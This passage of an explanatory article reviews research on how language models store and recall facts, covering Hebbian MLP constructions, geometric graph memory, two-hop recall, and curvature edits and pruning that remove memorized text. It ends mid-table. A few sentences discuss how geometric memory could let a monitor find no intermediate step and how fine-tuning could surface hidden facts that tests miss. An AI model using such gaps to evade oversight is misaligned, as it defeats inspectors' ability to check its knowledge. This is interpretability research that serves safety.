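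Their construction uses a gated MLP, a type common in recent language models, which multiplies the outputs of two matrices together. Garcia, Liu and colleagues, in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, a blog post about the work, give the formula in its simplest form:

φ(x) = (Ax) ⊙ (Gx)

B = (1/F) Σᵢ vᵢ φ(kᵢ)ᵀ

MLP(x) = Bφ(x)

Here, F is the number of facts, kᵢ is the key of a fact (such as the vector for "France") and vᵢ is its value (the vector for "Paris"). The matrices A and G contain random numbers, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The function φ turns each key into a scrambled list of numbers, and B adds up one term for every fact, all without training.

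For an example with two facts, let France be (1, 0) and Japan (0, 1), and let the answers Paris and Tokyo also be (1, 0) and (0, 1). Using small whole numbers in place of the random ones, let the rows of A be (1, 2), (−1, 1) and (2, 1), and the rows of G be (2, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1).

1. For France, A gives (1, −1, 2) and G gives (2, 1, 1). Multiplying them entry by entry gives φ = (2, −1, 2).
2. For Japan, A gives (2, 1, 1) and G gives (1, 1, −1), so φ = (2, 1, −1).
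3. The first row of B is half of France's list, (1, −0.5, 1), and the second is half of Japan's, (1, 0.5, −0.5).
4. Multiplying B by France's list gives (4.5, 0.5), so Paris scores 4.5 and Tokyo 0.5.
5. Multiplying B by Japan's list gives (0.5, 3), so Tokyo scores 3 and Paris 0.5.

The unwanted 0.5 is cross-talk, caused by a slight overlap between the two scrambled lists. Because the correct answer scores well above its rivals, the lookup can tolerate some error in the key. If attention supplied (0.9, 0.2) instead of France's exact vector, Paris would still lead by about 4.4 to 1.5. This tolerance matters because attention in a transformer rarely supplies an exact key.

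### How the number of parameters grows

Each additional fact adds cross-talk. For keys and values that point in well-spread directions, Garcia and colleagues show that the correct answer's lead is at least

1 − C√(F log F / (md)),

where d is the length of a key, m is the length of its scrambled list and C is a constant. The number of parameters is proportional to md. The lead therefore stays positive as long as the number of parameters grows in proportion to F log F, slightly faster than the number of facts. When keys or values cluster together, the MLP needs more.

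No method can beat this growth rate. The proof is a counting argument like the one that shows most tables are incompressible. If each parameter holds b bits, W parameters have at most 2^(bW) different settings. If each of F keys can have any of V values, there are V^F possible tables. The MLP needs a different setting for each table, so bW must be at least F log₂ V. A million facts, each with a million possible answers, need at least about 20 million bits, or 10 million parameters at 2 bits each.

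The construction's size grows at the best possible rate, with an extra logarithmic factor if one counts the bits in each parameter, but it is not the smallest possible. The most efficient version fits A and G to the particular facts instead of choosing them at random. It needed about 6 to 10 times as many parameters as an MLP trained in the usual way, but at most three times as many inside a one-layer transformer. An earlier formula by Nichani, Lee and Bietti needed 10 to 104 times as many parameters as this version.

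### A store that can be swapped out

Garcia and colleagues also tested whether they could change a transformer's facts by replacing its MLP. They trained a one-layer transformer around a fixed MLP that stored the author of each of 16,384 books. They then swapped in another MLP in which 10 per cent of the books had new authors, and left the rest of the transformer unchanged. They scored each edit from 0 to 1, rewarding new answers, correct responses to rephrased questions and unchanged facts elsewhere. Swapping trained MLPs scored 0.999, compared with 0.550 for the best competing method, which adjusts the existing weights, and 0.003 for ROME. Swapping MLPs built from the formula still scored above 0.98.

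This separates facts from mechanisms cleanly, but only because the researchers designed the transformer for it, removing connections that let information bypass the MLP and freezing parts of the attention layer. On a simpler recall task, a transformer that didn't have to work with a replacement MLP stored two to eight times as many facts for an MLP of the same size, apparently because attention was storing some of them. Ordinary training doesn't prevent attention from storing facts, so facts in an ordinary model are unlikely to stay in one replaceable component.

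### A short rule and a long table

In the constructed MLP, the rule for storing and reading facts is fully known and takes only a few lines of code. The random matrices add almost nothing to the description length, because a program can regenerate them from a short seed. But the table of a million facts still takes 20 million bits.

Knowing the rule doesn't make individual neurons readable either. In the two-fact example, the first entry of φ is 2 for both countries, so the first neuron can't distinguish them. With a million facts, each neuron's output weights mix contributions from all of them. Someone with only the finished MLP who tried to interpret it neuron by neuron might get no further than the researchers who studied athletes.

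The construction does partly answer their failure, because it shows that a dense lookup can have a short and complete explanation. It can even handle the step that made athletes difficult. Suppose the key for a two-token name is the sum of two unrelated vectors of length 1. With random A and G, the MLP measures the similarity of two keys by roughly the square of their dot product:

| Name in the prompt | Dot product with Michael Jordan's key | Squared |
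|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 2 | 4 |
| Michael Duncan | 1 | 1 |
| Tim Jordan | 1 | 1 |
| Tim Duncan | 0 | 0 |

Without squaring, the scores for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan add up to 2, and so do the scores for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. With squaring, the first pair totals 4 and the second totals 2, so the MLP responds to the combination of names and not just to each name separately.

But nobody has shown that trained language models use this mechanism. Garcia and colleagues prove that, under a mild technical condition, any MLP can be rewritten as a Hebbian memory for a set of its own inputs and outputs. The proof is an algebraic identity that holds whatever the MLP computes, including addition, so we can't use it to tell whether a particular MLP stores facts.

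They also used the construction to store up to 16,384 pairs of input and output vectors from the middle layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. The number of parameters grew at the predicted rate. The construction therefore works with vectors from a real model, but this test didn't examine how the model's own MLP produces its outputs. The researchers leave how pretrained models store facts to future work.

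The answer may well differ for those models. Trained MLPs need fewer parameters than the construction, so training must produce a more efficient arrangement. Pythia's MLPs are also not gated, and its athlete lookup spans several layers instead of one. It therefore remains reasonable to treat the lookup in trained models as a black box.

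## Memorized graphs: when stored facts acquire structure

The capacity estimates and the constructed MLPs both treat each fact as a separate entry. But the answer to one factual question is often the subject of another. Dallas is in Texas, and Texas has a capital. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, studied what networks do with such connections by making them memorize a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges. Each edge is an arbitrary fact that no rule can predict from the other edges. The networks still learned to answer questions about pairs of nodes they had never seen together.

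### Paths the network never saw whole

The researchers used a path-star graph, in which many separate paths of equal length lead out from one central node, the root. They report success on graphs with as many as 10,000 paths and 50,000 nodes. Every node has its own token, and training mixed two kinds of examples:

- Edge examples give a node and ask for one of its neighbours. They cover every edge in both directions.
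- Path examples give a leaf, the last node on a path, and ask for the whole path from the root to that leaf. They cover 75 per cent of the paths.

The test used the leaves of the remaining 25 per cent of paths. The network had been trained on every edge of these paths, but not on the paths themselves. The first step out from the root is the hardest, because the root may have 10,000 neighbours, while each later node has only one neighbour further out. To find the first step by lookup, the network would have to trace the path back from the leaf one edge at a time, without writing out the intermediate steps.

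In a stricter version, the researchers trained the models only on this first step, so they could not learn from the rest of the path. A 12-layer transformer and a Mamba model, which has a different architecture, chose correctly for up to 100 per cent of the held-out leaves. On the largest graphs, a random guess would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. When the graph is in the prompt instead of the weights, transformers do no better than chance on this task, even with only a few paths.

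This success is hard to explain if the network stores the edges in a lookup table. It would have to learn to chain several lookups, but training rewards only a correct final answer, not a partly correct chain. When the researchers froze the node vectors at their random starting values, which left them usable only as keys, the transformer hadn't learned the task after 50,000 passes through the data.

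### Five nodes stored in two ways

Let f(u)[v] be the score a network gives to node v as a neighbour of node u, and let Φ(u) be the vector for u. In its simplest form, an associative memory calculates

f(u)[v] = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v), where W = Σ Φ(u)Φ(v)ᵀ over all edges (u, v).

The matrix W holds the pairs, as in the Hebbian memory used to construct MLPs. The vectors are arbitrary and nearly at right angles to each other, so they reveal nothing about the graph. A geometric memory in its simplest form needs no matrix:

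f(u)[v] = Φ(u) · Φ(v)

Here, training has arranged the vectors so that their products reflect how close two nodes are in the graph.

A line of five nodes, A–B–C–D–E, can be represented associatively or geometrically. In the associative version, A is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), B is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) and so on, and W is a five-by-five matrix with a 1 for each pair of neighbours, in both orders, and 0 elsewhere. A geometric version places the nodes on a unit circle at 0, 30, 60, 90 and 120 degrees, so A is (1, 0), B is (0.87, 0.5), C is (0.5, 0.87), D is (0, 1) and E is (−0.5, 0.87).

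| Pair | Steps apart | Associative score | Geometric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0.87 |
| A and C | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| A and D | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| A and E | 4 | 0 | −0.50 |

In the associative version, C, D and E all score zero from A, so finding the nearest requires applying W repeatedly. In the geometric version, one multiplication is enough, even though no edge joins A to any of the three. The geometric version is less precise, however, because a neighbour's score is only 0.37 higher than that of a node two steps away. Each node also scores highest with itself, and a real network needs an extra mechanism to suppress that score.

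In the path-star graph, a geometric memory can give each path its own direction. The network can then answer a path question in a single step, rather than through a long chain of lookups, by picking the neighbour of the root whose vector is best aligned with the leaf's. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found this arrangement in their trained networks, where a leaf's vector was closer to the vector of the first node on its own path than to those of the first nodes on other paths.

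### Why the geometry is a puzzle

The geometry also appeared in networks trained only on edges, so path examples are not required for a network to organize its memory this way. After fine-tuning on the first step alone, one such network briefly reached high accuracy on unseen paths before deteriorating.

The networks had enough room for a table. Small networks could store the same graphs associatively when the researchers froze the node vectors and trained a single matrix. The table was also easier to learn. In a wide network, it formed in two training steps, while the geometry took a hundred or more.

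In modular addition, a rule replaced a table of memorized answers because the rule needed less total weight. A similar saving doesn't explain the geometry here. Storing the edges as a table takes about |E| log₂|V| bits for a graph with |E| edges and |V| nodes. Storing a geometry takes about |V| m log₂ Δ bits, where m is the number of coordinates per node and Δ is the number of values each coordinate must distinguish.

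For a ring of 15 nodes, one of the graphs in the study, the table takes about 59 bits. Placing the nodes on a circle takes two coordinates per node, each with about 7.5 possible values, or 87 bits in total. Storing every edge in both directions doubles the table to 117 bits, making it longer than the geometry. But small transformers also developed a geometry when they saw each edge in only one direction.

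Noroozizadeh and colleagues leave this "memorization puzzle" open. The geometry doesn't always form, since a small network with larger random starting vectors and a low learning rate stored the ring purely as a table. Higher learning rates, weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) made the result more geometric.

### Patterns that change slowly

The researchers have a partial explanation, based on a simpler model that consists only of node vectors, with no matrix that could store a table. It resembles Node2Vec, an older method for representing graphs as vectors. During training, its vectors come to depend mostly on patterns that change slowly from one node to the next. These patterns are the top eigenvectors of the graph's negative Laplacian, a matrix that records which nodes are neighbours and how many neighbours each one has.

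For the line of five nodes, the slowest pattern that isn't constant is roughly 0.95, 0.59, 0, −0.59, −0.95. These numbers give each node's position along the line. A pattern that changes sign at every edge contains only local detail. Repeatedly replacing each node's number with an average of its own and its neighbours' soon cancels out the alternating pattern, while the slow one lasts much longer. Each round also carries information one edge further, so the patterns that last relate distant nodes to each other.

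This preference for slow patterns is an example of spectral bias. Earlier explanations usually attributed it to pressures such as very short vectors, a penalty on large weights or training questions that span several edges. In this study it appeared without any of these, even when the vectors had 100 coordinates and the graph had far fewer than 100 nodes.

The mathematical argument is informal and incomplete, and it doesn't explain why deeper networks learn a geometry when they could also learn a table. The transformers' geometries were messier than those of the simple model. Noroozizadeh and colleagues conjecture that transformers mix the two kinds of memory, but they don't know how to separate them in a network with many layers.

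The main limitation is that all the evidence comes from symbolic tasks. Every node is a single token, there is only one kind of relation, and the networks are small or medium-sized and trained from scratch. The researchers tested path-finding on path-stars and a branching variant, where accuracy was above chance but much lower when the training and test paths didn't overlap. They accept that associative memory is enough to explain how models handle unrelated facts, which probably include most of the athlete and sport facts in the Google DeepMind study.

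### A vector that holds all the answers

In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) used a task closer to ordinary facts. They trained a one-layer transformer on 4,096 subjects with up to 16 relations, such as birthplace or occupation, and chose every answer at random. After training, each subject's vector held a mixture of all its answers, and the MLP only had to select the one for the relation in the question.

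To check this, they drew a new set of random facts, calculated subject vectors to encode them, and left the MLP unchanged. The transformer got many of the new facts right without further training. In the book-author experiment, researchers had changed the facts by replacing the MLP, but here the MLP is the shared mechanism and the vectors hold the facts. This supports the division between facts and mechanisms, but it also means that nobody can assume in advance which component holds which.

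The new arrangement doesn't compress the facts. With 16 relations, the 65,536 facts take about 790,000 bits at 12 bits each. The shortest vectors that stored them all had 128 coordinates, or about 520,000 numbers for the 4,096 subjects. That is 1.5 bits per number, not counting the rest of the transformer, so it doesn't beat the earlier capacity estimates.

When the vectors were too short, 78 to 84 per cent of the errors were answers for the right subject but the wrong relation, such as a person's birthplace instead of their occupation. The evidence from real language models is only correlational. Ravfogel and colleagues tested three open models on Wikipedia facts that the models had memorized, and tried to read each answer from the subject's vector with a linear formula. This worked for 53 to 55 per cent of the facts, while always guessing the most common answer worked for 14 to 18 per cent.

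### Reversed facts and facts learned by rote

Associative memory easily explains the reversal curse, in which models trained on "A is B" tend not to learn "B is A". Training in one direction adds Φ(A)Φ(B)ᵀ to the matrix, which gives a high score for B after A but not for A after B. A purely geometric memory would give both orders the same score, Φ(A) · Φ(B), provided the network uses one vector per entity for both input and output. The curse is therefore some evidence that language models store many facts associatively.

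The results on large path-star graphs complicate this, because transformers that had seen only outward edges failed to find paths both from the root and back from the leaf. But the small transformers formed a geometry from edges in one direction. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that leaving out the reverse edges damages either the geometry or the network's ability to retrieve information from it, but can't yet tell which.

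A different kind of inflexibility is easy to fix. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) made models memorize pairs of fictional names joined by a meaningless token, as in "Gene Finley [token] Cody Ross", with 100 pairs for each of five relations. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary questions about some of the pairs, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?"

For Qwen2.5-1.5B, one fine-tuning pass over 50 pairs per relation with a single wording raised accuracy on ten new wordings from 36 to 76 per cent. The effect held in eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and extended to questions in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. Questions about an unrelated relation did not bring out the memorized names. For books and their authors, fine-tuning on just one pair raised accuracy on new wordings to about 76 per cent.

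More repetition in the rote phase improved later accuracy on new wordings. After three passes over the author pairs, the model knew about half of them, and its later accuracy was 35 per cent. After ten passes, later accuracy was 98 per cent. The second phase therefore seems to attach a general way of asking to links the model has already memorized. Wu and colleagues warn that someone could use the same method to give memorized facts a harmful meaning. The result also means that a test with ordinary questions can miss a fact that a little fine-tuning would make accessible.

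### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

The Eiffel Tower example involves a single stored fact. Two-step, or two-hop, recall is harder because the model must use the answer to one lookup as the key for the next. Lindsey and colleagues traced an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Its answer therefore depended on the middle step, although they also found a weaker, direct route from Dallas to Austin.

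Models often know two facts but fail to combine them. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts and on two-step questions that used only some of those facts. The model learned to answer new two-step questions if their second fact had already been the second step of a training question. If the model had seen the second fact only by itself, its accuracy stayed near chance, even though it could recall that fact when asked directly.

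The order of the layers explains this. The model identifies the middle entity by about layer 5, so the second lookup has to happen in the layers above. But for a single-fact question, the lower layers find the answer and the upper ones only pass it on. Training on single facts therefore doesn't train the upper layers to retrieve them, which leaves the second fact stored too early in the network for the second lookup to use.

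Zhang and colleagues greatly improved accuracy by running the same layers twice, which let the second step use the same stored facts as the first. This may work less well when language models are trained in the usual way, to predict every token. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, designed networks that also run their layers twice and pass the middle entity from the first run to the second. Two of the three versions answered almost perfectly when trained only on the final answers. When they were trained to predict every token, their accuracy rose and then fell, even though they still recalled both facts.

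Whether larger models can combine stored facts seems to depend heavily on how they learned them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but could combine an invented fact with a real one. A real fact has usually appeared in many contexts, which may have taught the model to use it as a step in a longer chain.

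Two-step recall is difficult to measure on real facts because a model may produce the final answer without recalling the intermediate fact. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could guess the answer, the United States, from texts that mention her together with that country. Their test excludes questions where the first entity and the answer might have appeared together in training.

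Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, used combinations that few people would write about, such as the element whose atomic number is the age at which Tesla died. (He died at 86, so the answer is radon.) The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any steps:

| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |

Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5. These models date from 2025, and later ones may score higher. The results are strong evidence that models can combine facts without writing down the middle step, though not reliably.

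Storage can't be the only difficulty, because models also struggle when all the necessary facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a later part of the series that estimated 2 bits per parameter, tested this with questions that each came with three people's birth years and three statements that someone was born in the same year as someone else. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, got about 50 per cent right, where guessing would give 33 per cent. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of this advantage over guessing.

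Writing down the middle step makes the task much easier, and Ravfogel and colleagues prove why for their setting. Without that step, the model can either store the answer to every possible chain in the subject's vector or use a large MLP that stores every fact and looks up one step per layer. With 16 relations, the first option requires each subject's vector to cover 256 two-step chains and 4,096 three-step chains. Once the model has written "Texas", it can read the vector for Texas like that of any other subject, so it needs only one-step recall.

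### Inferences that no single entry contains

A table of the edges in the 50,000-edge path-star graph takes about 780,000 bits, and no rule makes it much shorter. A separate list matching each of the 10,000 leaves with the first node on its path would take another 133,000 bits, but a short program can replace this list by tracing the paths from the edge table. Individually incompressible facts can therefore support thousands of inferences that no single entry contains.

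This weakens the idea that an inspector could understand a model's knowledge by reading each stored fact. Two harmless facts may combine into something harmful, and there are far more chains of facts than individual facts. But if the model combines facts as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with Dallas and Austin, it is still reasonable to treat the individual lookups as black boxes, because the middle step shows up as a feature that researchers can observe or change.

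A geometric memory would be more troubling because a monitor that watched for a middle step might find nothing. In the path-star network, the inference took place during training, when the network aligned the vectors of the leaf and the first node, so the answer doesn't require the nodes between them to become active. If language models answer questions about real facts this way, their memory would contain conclusions as well as facts, but nobody has shown that they do.

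Storing facts in a geometry would also make them harder to change one at a time. An associative memory can gain or lose a pair without much effect on the others, but moving one node's vector in a geometric memory changes its relation to every other node. *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, which trained models on facts arranged in cycles, found that editing one fact could distort the arrangement of the rest.

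## Removing memorized text from a trained model: what else is lost

Researchers can also try to remove memorized material in bulk, without knowing what the model has stored. If stored text and shared mechanisms used separate weights, an edit could delete the text without damaging the mechanisms. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire (2025) tried such an edit in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. The edited language model almost stopped reciting its training text and its logical reasoning suffered little, but it became much worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts.

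### Sharp for one text, flat on average

The edit relies on the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply a model's error rises when its weights change. A direction in weight space is a way of changing many weights in fixed proportions. Moving a trained model a small distance ε along a direction raises its loss by about ½hε², where h is the curvature in that direction. The term linear in ε is negligible because training has brought the slope close to zero.

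Earlier studies had linked memorization to high curvature. If a model can reproduce a passage only because certain weights have exactly the right values, a slight change to them ruins the passage. Merullo and colleagues argue that when curvature is averaged over many texts, memorization is linked to low curvature instead. Suppose one direction in weight space helps with the grammar of all 1,000 texts in a sample and has a curvature of 1 on each, so its average is 1. Another direction stores a single memorized passage, with a curvature of 100 on that passage and 0 on the other 999 texts, so its average is only 0.1.

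Average curvature therefore roughly ranks directions by how widely the model uses them, and calculating it doesn't require a list of memorized texts. The researchers checked this ranking on OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data. In one middle-to-late layer, memorized text activated the bottom half of the directions 23 per cent more strongly than other text did, while other text activated the top tenth 26 per cent more strongly than memorized text did.

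### Taking a weight matrix apart

An exact calculation would need a number for every pair of weights in the model, which is far too many. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC, which handles one matrix W at a time:

1. They run the model on about 20 million tokens. At each token, they record the vector a that enters the matrix and the gradient g, which shows how the loss would change if the matrix's output changed.
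2. They average the products of these vectors to get two smaller matrices, A = E[aaᵀ] and G = E[ggᵀ].
3. They find the main directions (eigenvectors) of each. A direction vⱼ of A has a strength μⱼ, which is large if inputs often point that way. A direction uᵢ of G has a strength λᵢ, which is large if the loss is sensitive to that part of the output.
4. They rewrite W as a sum of components, W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ. The curvature for each component is approximately λᵢμⱼ.
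5. They keep the components with the highest curvature until these account for 60 per cent of the total, set the other coefficients Cᵢⱼ to zero, and rebuild the matrix.

For example, if the strengths are 6 and 4 for G and 7 and 3 for A, the four products are 42, 28, 18 and 12. The two largest make up 70 of the total 100, so the edit keeps them and drops the others. In OLMo-2 7B, the researchers edited two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25.

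### How much recitation stopped

The researchers gave the model the first 64 tokens of passages it had memorized and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. They also tested it on the last eight tokens of famous quotations, which they had not used to tune the edit. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about ordinary text. A perplexity of 19 means it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 19 equally likely tokens.

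| Version of the model | Training text recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Singular-value edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

BalancedSubnet, an earlier method that trains on examples of the text to forget, worked on text like its examples but left most of the quotations intact. The curvature edit suppressed both. The increase in perplexity is noticeable, since ordinary text takes about 0.25 more bits per token to encode.

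Exact recitation is a strict measure, however. A model that got each token right 93 per cent of the time, independently, would complete only 3 per cent of 48-token passages. The edited model's continuations did differ greatly from the originals, by about 70 per cent on average. But some of the text was still accessible, since the average exact match grew from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens when the researchers changed the position of the prompts. They do not claim to have fully removed any memories, and they expect that further training could bring some back.

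### From logic to arithmetic

Merullo and colleagues then measured how much of its original accuracy the edited model kept on other tasks:

| Kind of task | Share kept | Example, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | True-or-false expressions: 76.4% → 81.2% |
| Questions with the source supplied | 93–99% | TriviaQA with a Wikipedia page: 76.0% → 72.0% |
| Questions from memory | 74–86% | TriviaQA without the page: 78.0% → 64.8% |
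| Mathematics | 66–74% | GSM8K word problems: 67.5% → 44.7% |
| Recitation | 3–16% | Training text: 99.9% → 3.4% |

The two TriviaQA results are the most informative because they compare similar questions with and without the source. The model could still process a question and find the answer in the source, but it could no longer give some answers from memory.

The shares of original accuracy kept on each task are not strictly comparable. Guessing on the true-or-false expressions would be right about half the time, which would count as keeping 65 per cent of the original accuracy, while guessing is useless for recitation or word problems. A higher score also does not always mean better reasoning. In the paper's example of a corrected true-or-false answer, the edited model reached the right result, but its working still contained a logical mistake.

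The edit made the model worse at arithmetic. In one word problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Both before and after the edit, the model correctly worked out that Charleston had 80 sheep and Toulouse had 160, and that it needed to add 20, 80 and 160. The unedited model correctly answered 260, but the edited one answered 220. Accuracy also fell from 62.4 to 39.6 per cent on a task that involves counting objects, and from 29.2 to 11.6 per cent on multi-step arithmetic.

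There are at least two possible explanations for the loss of arithmetic. The model may have memorized pieces of arithmetic, such as the table of last digits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and each piece may be used in too few texts to have high average curvature. Or it may use a precise general method that depends on rarely used directions. Merullo and colleagues say their results can't distinguish between these explanations. Suppressing particular passages doesn't have to damage arithmetic, since BalancedSubnet left accuracy on the word problems at 61.0 per cent, but it also left most of the quotations in place.

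The edit damaged some types of fact much more than others. Accuracy on questions about countries' largest cities and bands' lead singers barely changed, while accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78 per cent of its original value. The researchers ranked the types of fact by roughly how often the two names in them appear together in text, using data from a related model, and found that accuracy fell much more for the rare types. The edited model could still name the capital of France and correctly continue the preamble to the United States Constitution, but it could no longer continue "Double, double toil and trouble" from *Macbeth*. These are single examples, but they fit the idea that the edit removes what the model seldom uses, whether or not it is memorized.

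### What pruning removes first

Studies of pruning, which deletes weights to reduce the computation a model needs, had already found that abilities are lost in a similar order. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) pruned models with up to 33 billion parameters and recorded what share of the weights they could delete before accuracy fell by more than 5 per cent of its original value. They could delete only 30 to 40 per cent when the model had to answer from memory, but 50 to 60 per cent when the prompt contained the answer.

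In a stricter test, the prompt contradicted a fact from training and the model had to give the prompt's answer, so recall could not help. Researchers could delete 70 per cent of the model's weights in this test. Pruned models also kept much of their ability to learn a simple mathematical rule from examples in the prompt. Smaller models trained from scratch showed the same pattern, which is consistent with the capacity estimates. *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (2025) likewise found that pruning reduced knowledge more than reasoning.

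However, pruning can damage reasoning. Lucas, Behdin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction*, found that pruning harms models that write out long chains of reasoning more than it usually harms performance on ordinary language tasks. In *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long–Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026), a pruned model lost 1.9 percentage points on GSM8K but 14.0 points on AIME, a much harder mathematics test. Its average reasoning on GSM8K also grew from 386 to 799 tokens.

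The order of loss may partly depend on the pruning method. The methods Jin and colleagues used try to preserve each layer's output on a small sample of text. A skill the model needs for every sentence will affect its outputs on that sample, but most individual facts won't come up in it. Lucas and colleagues improved their results significantly by adding the model's own chains of reasoning to the sample. The curvature edit may also depend on its sample, because its averages come from a particular 20 million tokens. If those tokens had come mainly from arithmetic exercises, the directions for addition would presumably have ranked much higher.

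### Memories that use the general machinery

Successfully removing memorized text does not show that the model had a separate mechanism for it. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) continued training Pythia models on data with new passages inserted. Once a model had memorized a passage, they replaced the model's activations for the prompt with activations from random text, one position at a time. This changed only some of the tokens that followed. The model produced the rest by ordinary prediction, much as a person can often guess a forgotten word in a poem from the grammar.

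Passages with shuffled tokens were generally harder for the models to memorize than normal text, and better models memorized longer stretches of both. Huang and colleagues also tested methods for unlearning memorized text, which often failed to remove it and made the models worse in general. They concluded that isolating verbatim memorization without damaging a model would be very hard. The curvature edit worked better than they expected, but its effects on arithmetic and facts partly support their conclusion.

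*Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) examined memorization more closely in small transformers trained from scratch. In one experiment, a four-layer model learned 40,000 sums of four-digit numbers, of which 5 per cent had wrong answers. A wrong entry might be 3012 + 2473 = 7143, when the correct answer is 5485. No rule could produce the wrong answers, so the model had to memorize them.

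This model learned the rule first and memorized answers later, the reverse of the order in modular addition. After 4,000 training steps, it gave the correct answer to nearly all the sums with wrong labels, though it had never seen those correct answers. It later memorized the wrong answers, but still computed the true answer before producing the memorized one. When the researchers read out the first digit of the answer from an intermediate layer, it matched the true sum about 50 per cent of the time and the memorized answer about 10 per cent. One layer later, it matched the memorized answer almost every time.

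The researchers traced this change to slightly altered neurons. One neuron was active for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. After the model memorized the wrong answer 6108 for 3536 + 4028, the neuron kept this general pattern, but its activation on that problem dropped from 2.07 to 0.18, which weakened the correct answer, 7564. In terms of the two-part code, the network stored the exceptions as small corrections to the neurons that carry out the rule.

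The same dependence appeared in a second task, with questions such as "Who is the crush of Adam's mentor?" Deleting the mentor from the model's activations made the memorized wrong answer substantially less likely, even though the model could have linked each question directly to that answer without working out who the mentor was.

The dependence seems to run mainly one way, with memorization relying on the model's general mechanisms. In the addition model, replacing the activations of the later neurons with those from before memorization mostly removed the wrong answers and left accuracy on new sums at 100 per cent. Merullo and colleagues saw something similar in an image classifier they trained with random labels on a tenth of its images. After the curvature edit, it reproduced only 3.5 per cent of the memorized labels, down from 81.6 per cent, and gave the true label for 66.5 per cent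 of those images, up from 10.5 per cent. Its accuracy on new images also rose, from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent. A one-way dependence would explain how Goodfire could suppress recitation and keep logical reasoning although the two are entangled.

### A direction for reasoning

Other researchers have looked for the split in a model's activations instead of its weights. In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested four model families on questions that need reasoning, such as word problems, and questions that need recall, such as the capital of a country. They subtracted the average activation for recall questions from the average for reasoning questions, which gave one direction in the residual stream that separated the two kinds of question.

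They then added this direction to the activations on reasoning questions and subtracted it on recall questions, after tuning the amount on separate examples. Gemma2-9B's accuracy on reasoning questions from a collection of exams rose from 29.2 to 44.7 per cent, but Mistral-7B's rose only from 20.8 to 21.7. Accuracy on obscure factual questions rose by at most 2.2 percentage points. The direction clearly affects performance in some models, but these results are too uneven to suggest that it is a general switch between reasoning and recall.

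Hong and colleagues also found that an exam question's position along the direction correlated with how much reasoning the question needs, as rated by GPT-4o. The correlation was 0.84 in Llama 3 8B and 0.75 in Mistral-7B. Programming tasks, which need both recall and reasoning, fell near the middle.

Other properties of the questions could produce the same separation. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) tested Qwen3-0.6B on 400 questions, with the two groups matched approximately for length. A single direction classified 99.75 per cent of them correctly, but a classifier that used only the words in the questions got 96 per cent. The direction may therefore partly reflect the difference between mathematical vocabulary and trivia. After the model had gone through reinforcement learning on word problems, a newly calculated direction still separated the groups almost perfectly, but its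 average cosine similarity with the old one was only 0.45, an angle of about 63 degrees.

Nabi, an independent researcher, studied only one small model and did not test whether changing the direction affects the answers. But the result is a good reason not to treat the direction as a permanent part of a model. Even a stable direction would only show what kind of task the model is doing, not which weights hold the facts.

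### Why no weight is purely a memory

The evidence fits a gradient much better than a boundary. Curvature changes by degrees, and the researchers chose the 60 per cent cut-off by trial. The ranking also measures how widely the model uses something, not whether a rule can compress it. A very common fact, such as the capital of France, may therefore rank with the shared mechanisms. A general method that few texts require could rank with the memorized passages, which may be what happened to arithmetic.

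The edit can't identify single weights as memories either, because every component spreads across the whole matrix. Take a small matrix with 3 and 1 in its first row and 1 and 3 in its second. It is the sum of two components:

| Matrix | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3, 1 | 1, 3 |
| Widely used component | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
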